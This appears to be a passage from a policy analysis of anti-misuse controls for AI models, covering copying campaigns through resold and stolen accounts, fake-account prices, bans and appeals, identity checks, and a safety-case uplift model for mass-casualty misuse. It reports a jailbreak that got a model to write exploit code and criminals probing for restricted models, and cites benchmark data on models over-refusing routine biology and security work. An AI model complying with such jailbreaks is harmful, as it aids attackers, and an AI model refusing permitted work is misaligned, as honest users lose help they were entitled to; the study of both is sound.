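|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | 0.04 cents | 0.02 cents | 0.005 cents |
| $5 | 0.75 cents | 0.43 cents | 0.09 cents |
| $100 | 15 cents | 8.7 cents | 1.8 cents |
| $1,000 | $1.50 | 87 cents | 18 cents |

Accounts priced at $5 each would have added about 5% to the token cost of Alibaba's spring campaign. A price of $100 would have roughly doubled the cost, but 25,000 accounts would still have come to $2.5 million, which a large technology company might well pay for training data it values.

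The number of exchanges an account makes before it is caught matters as much as its price. Catching accounts after 667 exchanges instead of 5,700 raises the account cost per exchange more than eightfold. Moonshot made only 56 of its own exchanges per account, so even a $5 account would have added about 9 cents to each. But those accounts belonged to a proxy network, which may have spread their cost over other customers' traffic.

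### Resellers and stolen cards

Copiers generally buy access to Claude and other American models through proxy services, also known as transfer stations, rather than opening accounts themselves. Anthropic says these services create thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with unrelated customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

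Specialisation makes accounts cheaper because a reseller can use the same staff, software and supply of cards for many customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An honest customer who wanted a second account would have to set it up from scratch.

Stolen cards undermine metered pricing as well as bans. The abuser pays only for the account, while the cardholder or the provider may bear the loss. Alibaba's first pool used virtual cards, which are temporary card numbers and aren't necessarily stolen, so Anthropic may have been paid for some of the copying it was trying to stop.

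Some companies copy Claude without holding an account that Anthropic could ban. SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' traffic. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect the conversations. Banning SenseTime's accounts would not have stopped it from buying conversations, and banning the shell company's customers one at a time would have left the company in business.

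Demand for cheap access is strong enough to attract fraudsters who target the buyers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole its customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

### Stolen keys

Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, took AI keys from several organisations they had broken into. They used one for about three weeks. In that time they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity company, kept up an attack on a nonprofit, and worked on their own shop for stolen payment cards.

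A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking political parties, media organisations and think tanks using only stolen keys. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform. Anthropic says that in all these cases the thieves got the keys from its customers' systems, not its own.

The owner of a stolen key bears most of the bill for its misuse and most of the penalty when the misuse is caught, because the provider cancels the key and the owner loses service. A high spending limit is meant to reward a trustworthy customer, but it also makes that customer's key more valuable to a thief.

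A thief also benefits from the victim's good record, because the provider at first attributes the thief's requests to the owner. The hacktivist deliberately blended in with the owners' traffic. A provider that relies on account age may therefore trust an intruder more than an honest newcomer.

Short-lived keys limit the damage from theft. The seven-day rule in Anthropic's Defense Access programme would have cut the three weeks to one, provided the thieves had lost access to the victim's systems. Replacing a key may not help if the computer is infected. Anthropic describes malware that kept checking for new credentials after the victim reset the old ones.

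### What a fake account costs

None of these reports gives a market price for a fraudulent Claude account. But researchers have measured the prices of fake accounts on other services for more than a decade, and their data show what makes those prices rise.

In the earliest of these studies, *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues worked with Twitter and bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, at a median price of 4 cents. Sellers also offered accounts on other services, and asked 10 cents for an unverified Facebook account and 45 cents to $1.50 for a phone-verified one. Phone verification therefore multiplied the price by roughly 5 to 15, although the team could not test whether the Facebook offers were genuine.

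Some sellers held accounts for months before selling them because buyers wanted older ones. A provider that trusts accounts more as they age can expect sellers to do the same. Waiting is easy for a seller who can create thousands of accounts at once and leave them alone.

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) tested whether a provider could push up the price of accounts. It draws on 4,695 Google accounts bought over ten months and another 300,000 that Google supplied. The price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30–40% after sellers found ways to use free internet phone numbers. It stayed down until Google penalised the phone carriers that appeared most often in abuse.

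According to the slides for *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, phone-verified accounts cost $85 to $500 per thousand, 10 to 100 times as much as accounts without phone verification. In January, Google blocked some internet phone numbers and allowed others to verify only one account each, and prices returned to their earlier level. When the team bought more accounts in April, only 12% used numbers from the carrier that had previously supplied 80%, because the sellers had found other numbers.

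This is the clearest evidence that a countermeasure raised prices. Reversing a fall of 30–40% means an increase of 43–67%, which is a good result for a change to Google's sign-up rules. But the increase was only a few cents on most accounts, and the sellers adapted within about three months, apparently at higher cost.

The most recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to receive the text message that verifies a new account on more than 500 services. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025. The table shows what 24,000 verifications would cost at those prices, and how much that would add to the cost of each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February.

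| Country of the phone number | Price per verification | 24,000 verifications | Added per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $118,000 | 0.74 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | $78,000 | 0.49 cents |
| United States | $0.26 | $6,200 | 0.04 cents |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2,400 | 0.015 cents |

These figures leave out payment cards, proxies and the work of running the accounts, so a working Claude account must cost more. But they show that a phone check adds little to the cost. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

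Low prices can also be misleading. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If buyers pay for failures, each working number from the first seller costs almost five times the listed price. The difference was largely due to whether the numbers belonged to physical SIM cards. Services find those numbers harder to distinguish from ordinary customers' numbers.

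The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. A Japanese verification costs 19 times as much as an American one, a far larger difference than Google achieved in 2014. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ID rules from that of the card prices, and a buyer who doesn't need a Japanese number can choose another country. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries.

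Phone verifications cost more on services where the number's country matters. WhatsApp and Telegram show users each other's phone numbers, and verifications there average $1.02 and $0.89, compared with $0.08 to $0.12 on most large social networks. An AI provider could create a similar constraint by requiring the phone, payment card and network address to come from the same country. It is unclear whether this would cost a well-equipped reseller much, since Moonshot's accounts already appeared to be mostly in Singapore and Japan.

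### Bans, identity checks and shared warnings

Anthropic tries to find the organisation behind a suspicious network and ban all its accounts together. This is better than banning them one at a time, because it interrupts the traffic and forces the abuser to keep a reserve. Alibaba had a reserve, so it lost only the price of its first pool of accounts, which was about $25,000 if accounts cost $5 each. At the invented price of 8.8 cents per exchange, its peak traffic would have used $25,000 of tokens in a little over two hours. If accounts cost $100 each, the loss would have equalled about two days of tokens at that rate.

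In a much larger ban, Twitter worked with Thomas and McCoy's team to disable 95% of the accounts that the 27 sellers had registered, several million in all. Sellers did not noticeably raise their prices. But Twitter had already suspended 90% of the 14,067 accounts that the researchers bought immediately afterwards, and 54% of another 6,879 that they bought two weeks later.

The cost of a working account therefore rose sharply, although the listed price did not show it. Accounts sold for 4 cents each, but 90% were useless, so a working one cost 40 cents. Two weeks later it cost just under 9 cents, still about twice the original price. Some sellers promised to replace faulty accounts, in which case they, not the buyers, would have borne the loss. A mass ban can make accounts scarce briefly, but to keep them scarce the provider has to catch new ones at sign-up.

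Anthropic also requires identity checks when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. This spares most customers the check, but it also lets an abuser's next account operate without one until it looks suspicious too. The check therefore reduces the number of exchanges an abuser gets from each account but does not change the price of buying a new one.

Abusers can sometimes get other people to pass identity checks for them. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic investigated tricked victims into completing genuine identity checks on other services, then took over the verified sessions. It also ran a system that mass-produced verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. Identity checks presumably still raise the price of an AI account, but none of these studies measures by how much.

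Companies that share warnings should be better able to act against resellers, which sell access to several companies' models. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of spotting a reseller in a given month, there would be a 27% chance that at least one would spot it. A warning would let the others act too, if they could recognise the reseller on their own systems. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and information from industry partners helped it identify some of the copiers in February. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that resellers exploited most.

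Anthropic's totals do not suggest that these measures reduced the copying.

| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million in three months |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million in three months |

Alibaba's traffic seems to have grown even after Anthropic wrote to the senators. The spring campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. If the September total counts the same kind of traffic, at least 122 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July, or nearly 2.2 million a day.

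Better detection could explain part of the increase, since Anthropic may have only later attributed older traffic to Alibaba. The copying might also have grown faster without the bans. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish how much traffic fell after each ban, how long it took to recover, and what resellers charged before and after. A lasting rise in resellers' prices would be good evidence that accounts had become harder to replace.

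Anthropic now has Claude give a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes each exchange less useful to copiers for training. A copier may therefore need more accounts to get the same benefit, though this doesn't make accounts any scarcer.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Bans might work better against people who attack computers than against copiers, because attackers may need fewer accounts and have less money. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity, matched the summary to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and scored the account's risk from 0 to 100.

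The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated attacks, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Another possible explanation is that bans and refusals drove away casual abusers, which would make the remaining group look more dangerous even if the number of serious attackers stayed the same.

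In the study, about 69% of the attackers Anthropic had caught used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The sample can't show how common these uses are among all attackers, because the team selected accounts whose activity it could describe in enough detail. It also can't show what the attackers did next.

To measure whether bans keep attackers out, the researchers would need to link accounts to people. They treat each account as a separate actor, so someone who came back twice after being banned could count as three. The study doesn't report how many users returned, how soon, or what they paid for a new account. It shows that Anthropic can find and ban attackers, but not that the bans kept them out. Alibaba's spring campaign used about 30 times as many accounts as the study covered.

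### Models that few accounts can reach

The evidence that accounts are hard to replace is stronger when a provider grants them individually. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public. Every copying campaign it has found targeted a publicly available model.

The Russian-speaking group that captured identity checks sought both ordinary and restricted access. It stole working API keys belonging to an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar methods. Its stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes to that model and all failed, although the ordinary keys had been easy enough to steal and use.

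That example covers one group, and Anthropic can describe only the attempts it noticed. It also reports that criminals look for access to restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes, so each partner it approves is another place where someone could steal access.

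## What each approach costs legitimate users

The vetting that keeps criminals from using restricted models also excludes honest people who lack the right documents, employer or nationality. Arguments about whether this burden is fair usually rest on one of three standards.

Supporters of prices, rate limits and puzzles argue that these controls treat everyone equally, because the same rule applies to every user and every request. Critics want the burden to be equal, because a $20 charge that one customer doesn't notice may be two days' pay for another. Supporters of content filters and account checks want restrictions to fall mainly on the requests or people most likely to do harm. That requires a good measure of risk, and when misuse is rare, even a very accurate filter refuses more honest users than malicious ones.

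### A thousand refusals to catch ten

In the earlier example, ten requests in a million are harmful. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.1% of the rest blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests to catch at most ten harmful ones. Even if it caught all ten, its error rate would have to fall to 0.001% before it made as few wrong refusals as correct ones. Anthropic's January 2026 filter refused 0.05% of traffic, which is 50 times that share.

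If 1,000 mistakes each waste ten minutes, honest users lose about 167 hours. That is a small loss for stopping ten attempts to build a weapon, but a large one for stopping ten scam messages.

The average also doesn't show who loses the time. If wrongful refusals were spread evenly across requests, someone who sends 20 requests a day would get one about every 50 days. But suppose 1% of requests concern biology and all the wrongful refusals occur there. The filter then refuses 10% of legitimate biology requests, and a biologist who sends 20 a day gets two refusals a day. Refusals disrupt AI agents more, because a single one can end a long job. If each step had a 10% chance of refusal and any refusal ended the job, an agent would finish a 50-step analysis about once in 200 attempts.

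### Biologists

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. A broad filter let the company release the model for other uses weeks or months sooner than a precise one would have. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester found the model handed about 8% of a set of economically useful tasks, mostly science questions, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Constantin reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

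The 85% cut in those blocks in August mostly helped patients, students and clinicians, who can now ask Fable about symptoms or lab results. Professional biology questions still go to a weaker model, so the people still affected are those who could probably do the most with Fable.

Other companies' models vary widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) includes three versions of each protein-design task, which differ mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%, with Kimi K2.6 the highest. Since each version made up a third of the requests, Kimi must have refused more than four in five of those about human proteins.

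The models that refused most weren't the best at distinguishing requests about dangerous targets from requests about human proteins. Each model's score was its refusal rate for the most dangerous targets minus its rate for human proteins, so perfect sorting would score 1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without catching more of the dangerous requests. Grok also refused every attempt at 15 openly harmful requests, which suggests that a model can be strict about those without turning away most biologists, although a real abuser would disguise the request.

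*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a danger hidden in the details, such as an attached file containing a toxin's sequence. The 16 combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the dangerous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones.

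Most of the refusals came from the providers' separate filters. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. One routine task asked for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research, and the team thinks words like "toxin" triggered the filters. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, so a provider could reasonably refuse some of them to the general public.

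*BioTIER (2026)* reports more encouraging results. Most of the 52 models it tested answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, and it found that models can refuse a larger share of dangerous questions without refusing a larger share of harmless ones. The three studies are compatible if professional work is harder to recognise as harmless than everyday biology.

### Security staff

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 requests from students defending live computer systems against professional attackers in an American competition. Every request had a defensive purpose. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests or answered them too vaguely to be useful. That rate was 43.8% for making systems harder to attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for reading logs.

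The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised and 11.6% of the others. Removing the statement from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%, so the statement seems to have made refusal more likely. That is frustrating for an honest defender, but an attacker can make the same claim. A verified account is better evidence because it is harder to fake.

Security filters have also led to more refusals for ordinary programmers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak that led to the June export controls. Amazon researchers had got the model to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. The classifier it trained to block the technique therefore withheld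 help that other models already gave, and the company says it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that its users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

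*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models (2026)* proposes a way to account for such losses. It rates a request by how much it would contribute to an attack and how dangerous that attack would be, but also by its value to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. Under this version of the proportional standard, a model could help with a common defensive task despite some risk.

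### Topics, languages and dialects

False refusals also affect people with no technical interests. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tested several systems with neutral Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and found refusal rates from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the system. In September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, one of several unannounced changes the team noticed. Customers usually learn about a refusal only when it happens, whereas they can look up token prices in advance.

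The evidence on language is mixed. *TukaBench (2026)* tested models on harmless prompts in English and six African languages, and models often refused close to half of them overall. The clearer difference was that prompts in the African languages got more irrelevant or incoherent answers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures (2026)* found that in languages with little training data, models often answered harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Filters may therefore protect speakers of those languages less, rather than refuse them more. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models (2026)* found many more false refusals in Spanish than in Chinese when models were asked to rewrite hateful text to make it inoffensive.

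Dialect can also affect refusals, though not always in the expected direction. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models (2026)*, one small Llama model refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% of those in standard American English, while two other models refused almost no prompts in either. *Dialect vs Demographics (2026)* found that users who stated a Black identity got more refusals, whereas writing in African American English nearly removed the difference. Stating an identity, like the students stating their authorisation, can therefore increase refusals. These studies used different tasks and models, so they don't show which speakers a commercial filter would treat worst.

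### Prices in hours of work

Token prices don't depend on a user's income. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 4.8 (Data Science Dojo, 2026). Fable 5.2 is a fifth cheaper than Fable 5, so a hundred answers that each use 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost $5.60 in total.

The table converts that sum into working time at the US federal minimum wage and at $1.41 an hour, the lowest wage in Musser's propaganda model. The other two rows show how much money honest customers would have to come up with under two measures from the earlier examples: the elevenfold price rise needed to change a well-paid intruder's behavior and the $900 deposit needed to deter a scammer.

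| What the customer pays | Sum | At $7.25 an hour | At $1.41 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred answers at today's price | $5.60 | 46 minutes | 4 hours |
| The same answers at eleven times the price | $61.60 | 8.5 hours | 44 hours |
| A refundable deposit | $900 | 124 hours | 638 hours |

The provider eventually returns the deposit, but someone on the lower wage would first have to save 16 weeks' pay. A provider could charge less in poor countries, but resellers would then buy there, and the provider would have to verify where customers live to stop them. A free monthly allowance would help more if abusers couldn't claim it thousands of times.

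### Limits, puzzles and missing papers

A rate limit that customers cannot pay to raise treats rich and poor alike, and it stops a few large buyers from taking all the capacity. Critics say that in practice, limits favour customers with more resources. OpenAI's limits rise with a customer's spending, and Anthropic's highest standard spending cap is 400 times its lowest. A company can also spread work across its staff's accounts, while an independent researcher who reaches the limit has to wait. The copiers described in the previous section had thousands of accounts, so rate limits probably delayed them less than they would delay the researcher.

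Usage limits affect honest users who rely heavily on a model first. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans use it for up to half of their weekly allowance for a week, and then charged for it through usage credits. Anthropic didn't describe this as a control on misuse, but it shows which users a cap affects. Subscribers who used Fable for all their work would have reached the cap with half their allowance left, while those who asked a few questions a day might never have reached it.

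Puzzles favour people with fast machines. The 22-zero puzzle described earlier, which takes an ordinary computer 0.4 seconds, would take 21 seconds on an old phone that makes 200,000 tries a second. If the provider made the puzzle eight times harder, the phone would need nearly three minutes. An attacker's special hardware, a thousand times faster than the ordinary computer, would still finish in about three thousandths of a second. Solving the puzzle also drains the phone's battery.

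More than a billion adults have no bank account, and many of them can't pay for metered access. A reseller with stolen card numbers can pass a payment check that an honest person without a card would fail. Identity checks can also exclude legitimate users. Anthropic accepts documents from most but not all countries, rejects temporary paper IDs, and requires a phone or computer with a camera. Someone waiting for a replacement passport may be unable to get access, even if their requests are harmless.

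### Bans and appeals

After a false refusal, a user usually has to try again or accept a weaker model's answer, but a user who is mistakenly banned loses the whole service. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table also includes the counts Anthropic published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

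| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 42,000 reversals come to about 0.4% of the bans in that period. If the people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because a reseller who loses thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. But some honest users never appeal, and reviewers can reject valid appeals.

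The success rate of ban appeals roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have banned people less carefully or reviewed appeals more carefully, but the counts don't indicate which. They also don't separate bans for dangerous requests from bans for fraud or for living in an unsupported country.

Users' reports are one-sided, but they show what a mistaken ban could look like. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme described an agricultural technology company where about 70 people lost their Claude accounts on the same morning. Each got an email with an individual appeal form, and the company's administrators had no warning. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25 (2026)*, an OpenAI customer reported losing several days of work and getting no reply to an appeal. The campaign group No AI Lockout wants every private appeal to get a real review, a reason and a way to regain access.

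Appeals are little use to people excluded because of their location or nationality. Anthropic may ban an account created from an unsupported location, even if its owner has done nothing else wrong. The June export controls applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it shut out everybody three days after Fable 5's release. Fortune (2026) reported that the government and the company then spent two weeks negotiating terms. Individual customers could only wait until access returned on 1 July.

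### Documents or conversations

A week later, on 8 July, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could ask some users to prove their age or identity. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), the change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business accounts. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) says a check may involve a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's face. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the checks applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that they gave these users a way to appeal instead of losing the account outright.

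Techzine (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's privacy policy doesn't explain the "certain circumstances" it refers to. The triggers on Anthropic's help page, described earlier, also seem broader than those the spokesperson gave. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* noted that face templates may count as biometric data under some state laws. Users had already criticised Persona, the contractor that runs the checks, for how long it keeps data and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel.

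Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on the documents and that its staff look at the images only when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Limiting staff access reduces the number of people who handle a passport photo, but someone could still steal it. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

*Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) describes two cases in which identity documents were exposed. Hackers who broke into a contractor for the chat service Discord exposed about 70,000 government IDs, which users had submitted to appeal after software wrongly judged them to be under age. In September 2026, a criminal service offered scans of 153 million American and Canadian driving licences, reportedly traced to the company IDScan.net. Anthropic's description of its own check resembles the Discord case, since the people who hand over documents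 in both include some whom an automated system has wrongly flagged.

Filters affect privacy differently from identity checks. They refuse very few requests but have to scan all of them, including medical questions and draft letters to lawyers. This can be done without a person seeing the text, but the provider may keep a copy, as Anthropic does with Fable traffic. Which check is more intrusive depends on the user. A journalist with a confidential source may prefer to show a passport and keep the conversation private, while a dissident may fear a record of their name more than a program that scans their questions.

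With anonymous payment, users don't have to show identity documents or have their text read. A provider could sell prepaid codes for cash and serve whoever held one, which would also help people without bank cards. But a banned abuser would lose only the unused credit and could buy another code. The provider would also lose the account history that lets it trust an established customer more than a newcomer.

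### Proving personhood without a name

A personhood credential would show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account on the service, without revealing who that person is. It resembles the single free name that Friedman and Resnick proposed in 2001. Jain and colleagues argue that authenticity and privacy must be addressed together, and the credential is meant to provide both.

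One way to build it uses a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s. The issuer, perhaps a government office, has a public key made of two numbers, n and e, and a secret number d that reverses the effect of e:

(x^e)^d = x mod n

A user chooses a secret number m to serve as an account name, and a random number r to hide it. The issuer checks the user's passport and receives only

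m × r^e mod n

It signs this by raising it to the power d, which gives m^d × r. The user divides by r and is left with m^d, the issuer's signature on a number that the issuer has never seen. An AI company can check the signature by raising it to the power e and seeing whether m comes back. (Real systems sign a hash of m, which makes signatures harder to forge.)

If the issuer uses a separate key for each service and gives each person one signature per key, nobody can get a second account by asking again. The AI company can ban an account without learning whose it is, and two companies can't match their customers by comparing account names. A free monthly allowance for each person would then be practical, and prices would burden poorer users less.

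Someone still has to check a user's passport before issuing the credential. Kolas makes this point about zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. The European Union's age-checking app uses such proofs, but users first have to set it up with an ID or something similar. A security consultant claimed to have hacked a public version in under two minutes. The credential would also exclude people without documents, unless the issuer found another way to recognise them.

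Abusers could also rent credentials from people who don't want them, or trick those people into handing them over, as the Russian-speaking group did with identity checks. Because companies couldn't link the accounts, one company's warning would no longer help another find the same abuser. A credential, like an ordinary identity check, can't replace vetting for dangerous work.

A credential that nobody can replace also makes mistaken bans more serious. Today, someone banned by mistake may be able to start again with another email address, even if the rules forbid it. With one credential for life, that person could only appeal, and in the first half of 2026 Anthropic overturned about one ban for every nine appeals.

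## Do they hold against misuse that could kill many people?

A provider can reverse a mistaken ban, but banning someone who has already started an epidemic does nothing for the victims. The deterrence formula from the first section also works less well for mass-casualty misuse, because the attacker isn't after money, and someone who expects to die or go to prison won't worry about losing a deposit. Filters and bans can do more than prices against such attackers, but how much more depends on how patient they are and how many answers they need.

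### What attackers have spent

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside a government. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Stratfor, a firm that analyses geopolitical risk, puts the total cost of the cult's weapons work at tens of millions of dollars. According to Crime Library's *False Prophet*, a popular account, the building where the cult made nerve gas cost $10 million.

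Using an AI model would cost far less. The best guide to how many requests a novice might send is a harmless laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave beginners access to AI models for 39 sessions, and the beginners averaged 23 prompts a day, or about 900 in all. If each prompt used 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, 900 prompts would cost $108 at Fable 5.2's prices. The cult's nerve gas plant cost more than 90,000 times as much. The limits on Anthropic's lowest standard tier would allow all 900 prompts in under 20 minutes.

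Aum's biological programme failed for reasons other than money. The programme's head had done doctoral studies in virology and another senior member was a medical doctor, yet the cult's biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and doubts that it could have managed the later steps even with one. The cult's nerve gas did kill people. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, as saying that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe.

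The choice of control depends on the kind of help someone needs. A recipe may fit in one answer, so a filter has to stop the first request for it. Someone who needs weeks of coaching has to keep coming back, which gives a monitor many chances to notice the misuse.

### Safeguards measured in days

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate risk from such delays. They consider attempts by novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They define an attempt as spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Their uplift model accounts for how much work an attempt takes and how many people would give up before finishing.

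| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | Patience: how the time that novices will invest is distributed | Experts on the threat |
| p(t) | Chance of success after investing time t | Experts, plus tests of what the AI model can do |
| Q | Dangerous requests a novice makes per day with an unguarded AI model | Experts, plus the same tests |
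| E(r) | Extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards | Red-teamers |

The yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral takes each length of time a novice might invest, multiplies the chance of success by the share of novices who invest that much, and adds up the results. The calculation needs three versions of p(t): one for a world without the AI model, one for an unguarded AI model and one for the guarded version that the public gets. Uplift is the difference the guarded version makes:

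U = R(guarded) − R(no model)

The paper's printed formula for R(no model) uses the success curve for the unguarded model. This must be a mistake, because under the definitions it should use the no-model curve. As printed, the formula would give a negative uplift whenever safeguards slowed anyone down.

Safeguards enter through E(r):

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A novice who has received r answers has made as much progress as someone with an unguarded model would make in r/Q days, but has taken E(r) days longer.

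To estimate E(r), red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain over time. Constant bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so the system notifies them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods that testers can't use.

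In an invented example, an attack takes a novice 40 days of work with an unguarded AI model and 150 days without one. The time novices keep trying before they give up follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/60). Ten novices try each year, one in a hundred of those who finish the work succeeds, and each success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths a year are then 1,000 times the share who finish.

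| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected deaths a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 150 | 8% | 82 | None |
| Unguarded model | 40 | 51% | 513 | 431 |
| Safeguards add one day | 41 | 50% | 505 | 423 |
| Safeguards add 60 days | 100 | 19% | 189 | 107 |

Safeguards that take a day to defeat do almost nothing to reduce the uplift an attacker gets from the AI model, while those that take 60 days remove three-quarters of it. At 110 days the uplift would disappear, because the attacker could work just as fast without the model.

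Filters and bans both add time in this calculation. The 60 days might consist of 48 days spent looking for ways past a filter and 12 days spent replacing six banned accounts, at two days each. If stolen accounts reduced the replacement time to an hour, the six bans would add only six hours, and 23% of novices would persist instead of 19%.

The price of tokens deters very few people. Someone who earns $20 an hour has to work five and a half hours to pay the $108 bill, which lowers the share who persist from 51.3% to 50.8%. The provider would have to raise its prices elevenfold to deter the well-paid intruder in the earlier example. That increase would lower the share here only to 45%, and every honest customer would have to pay it too.

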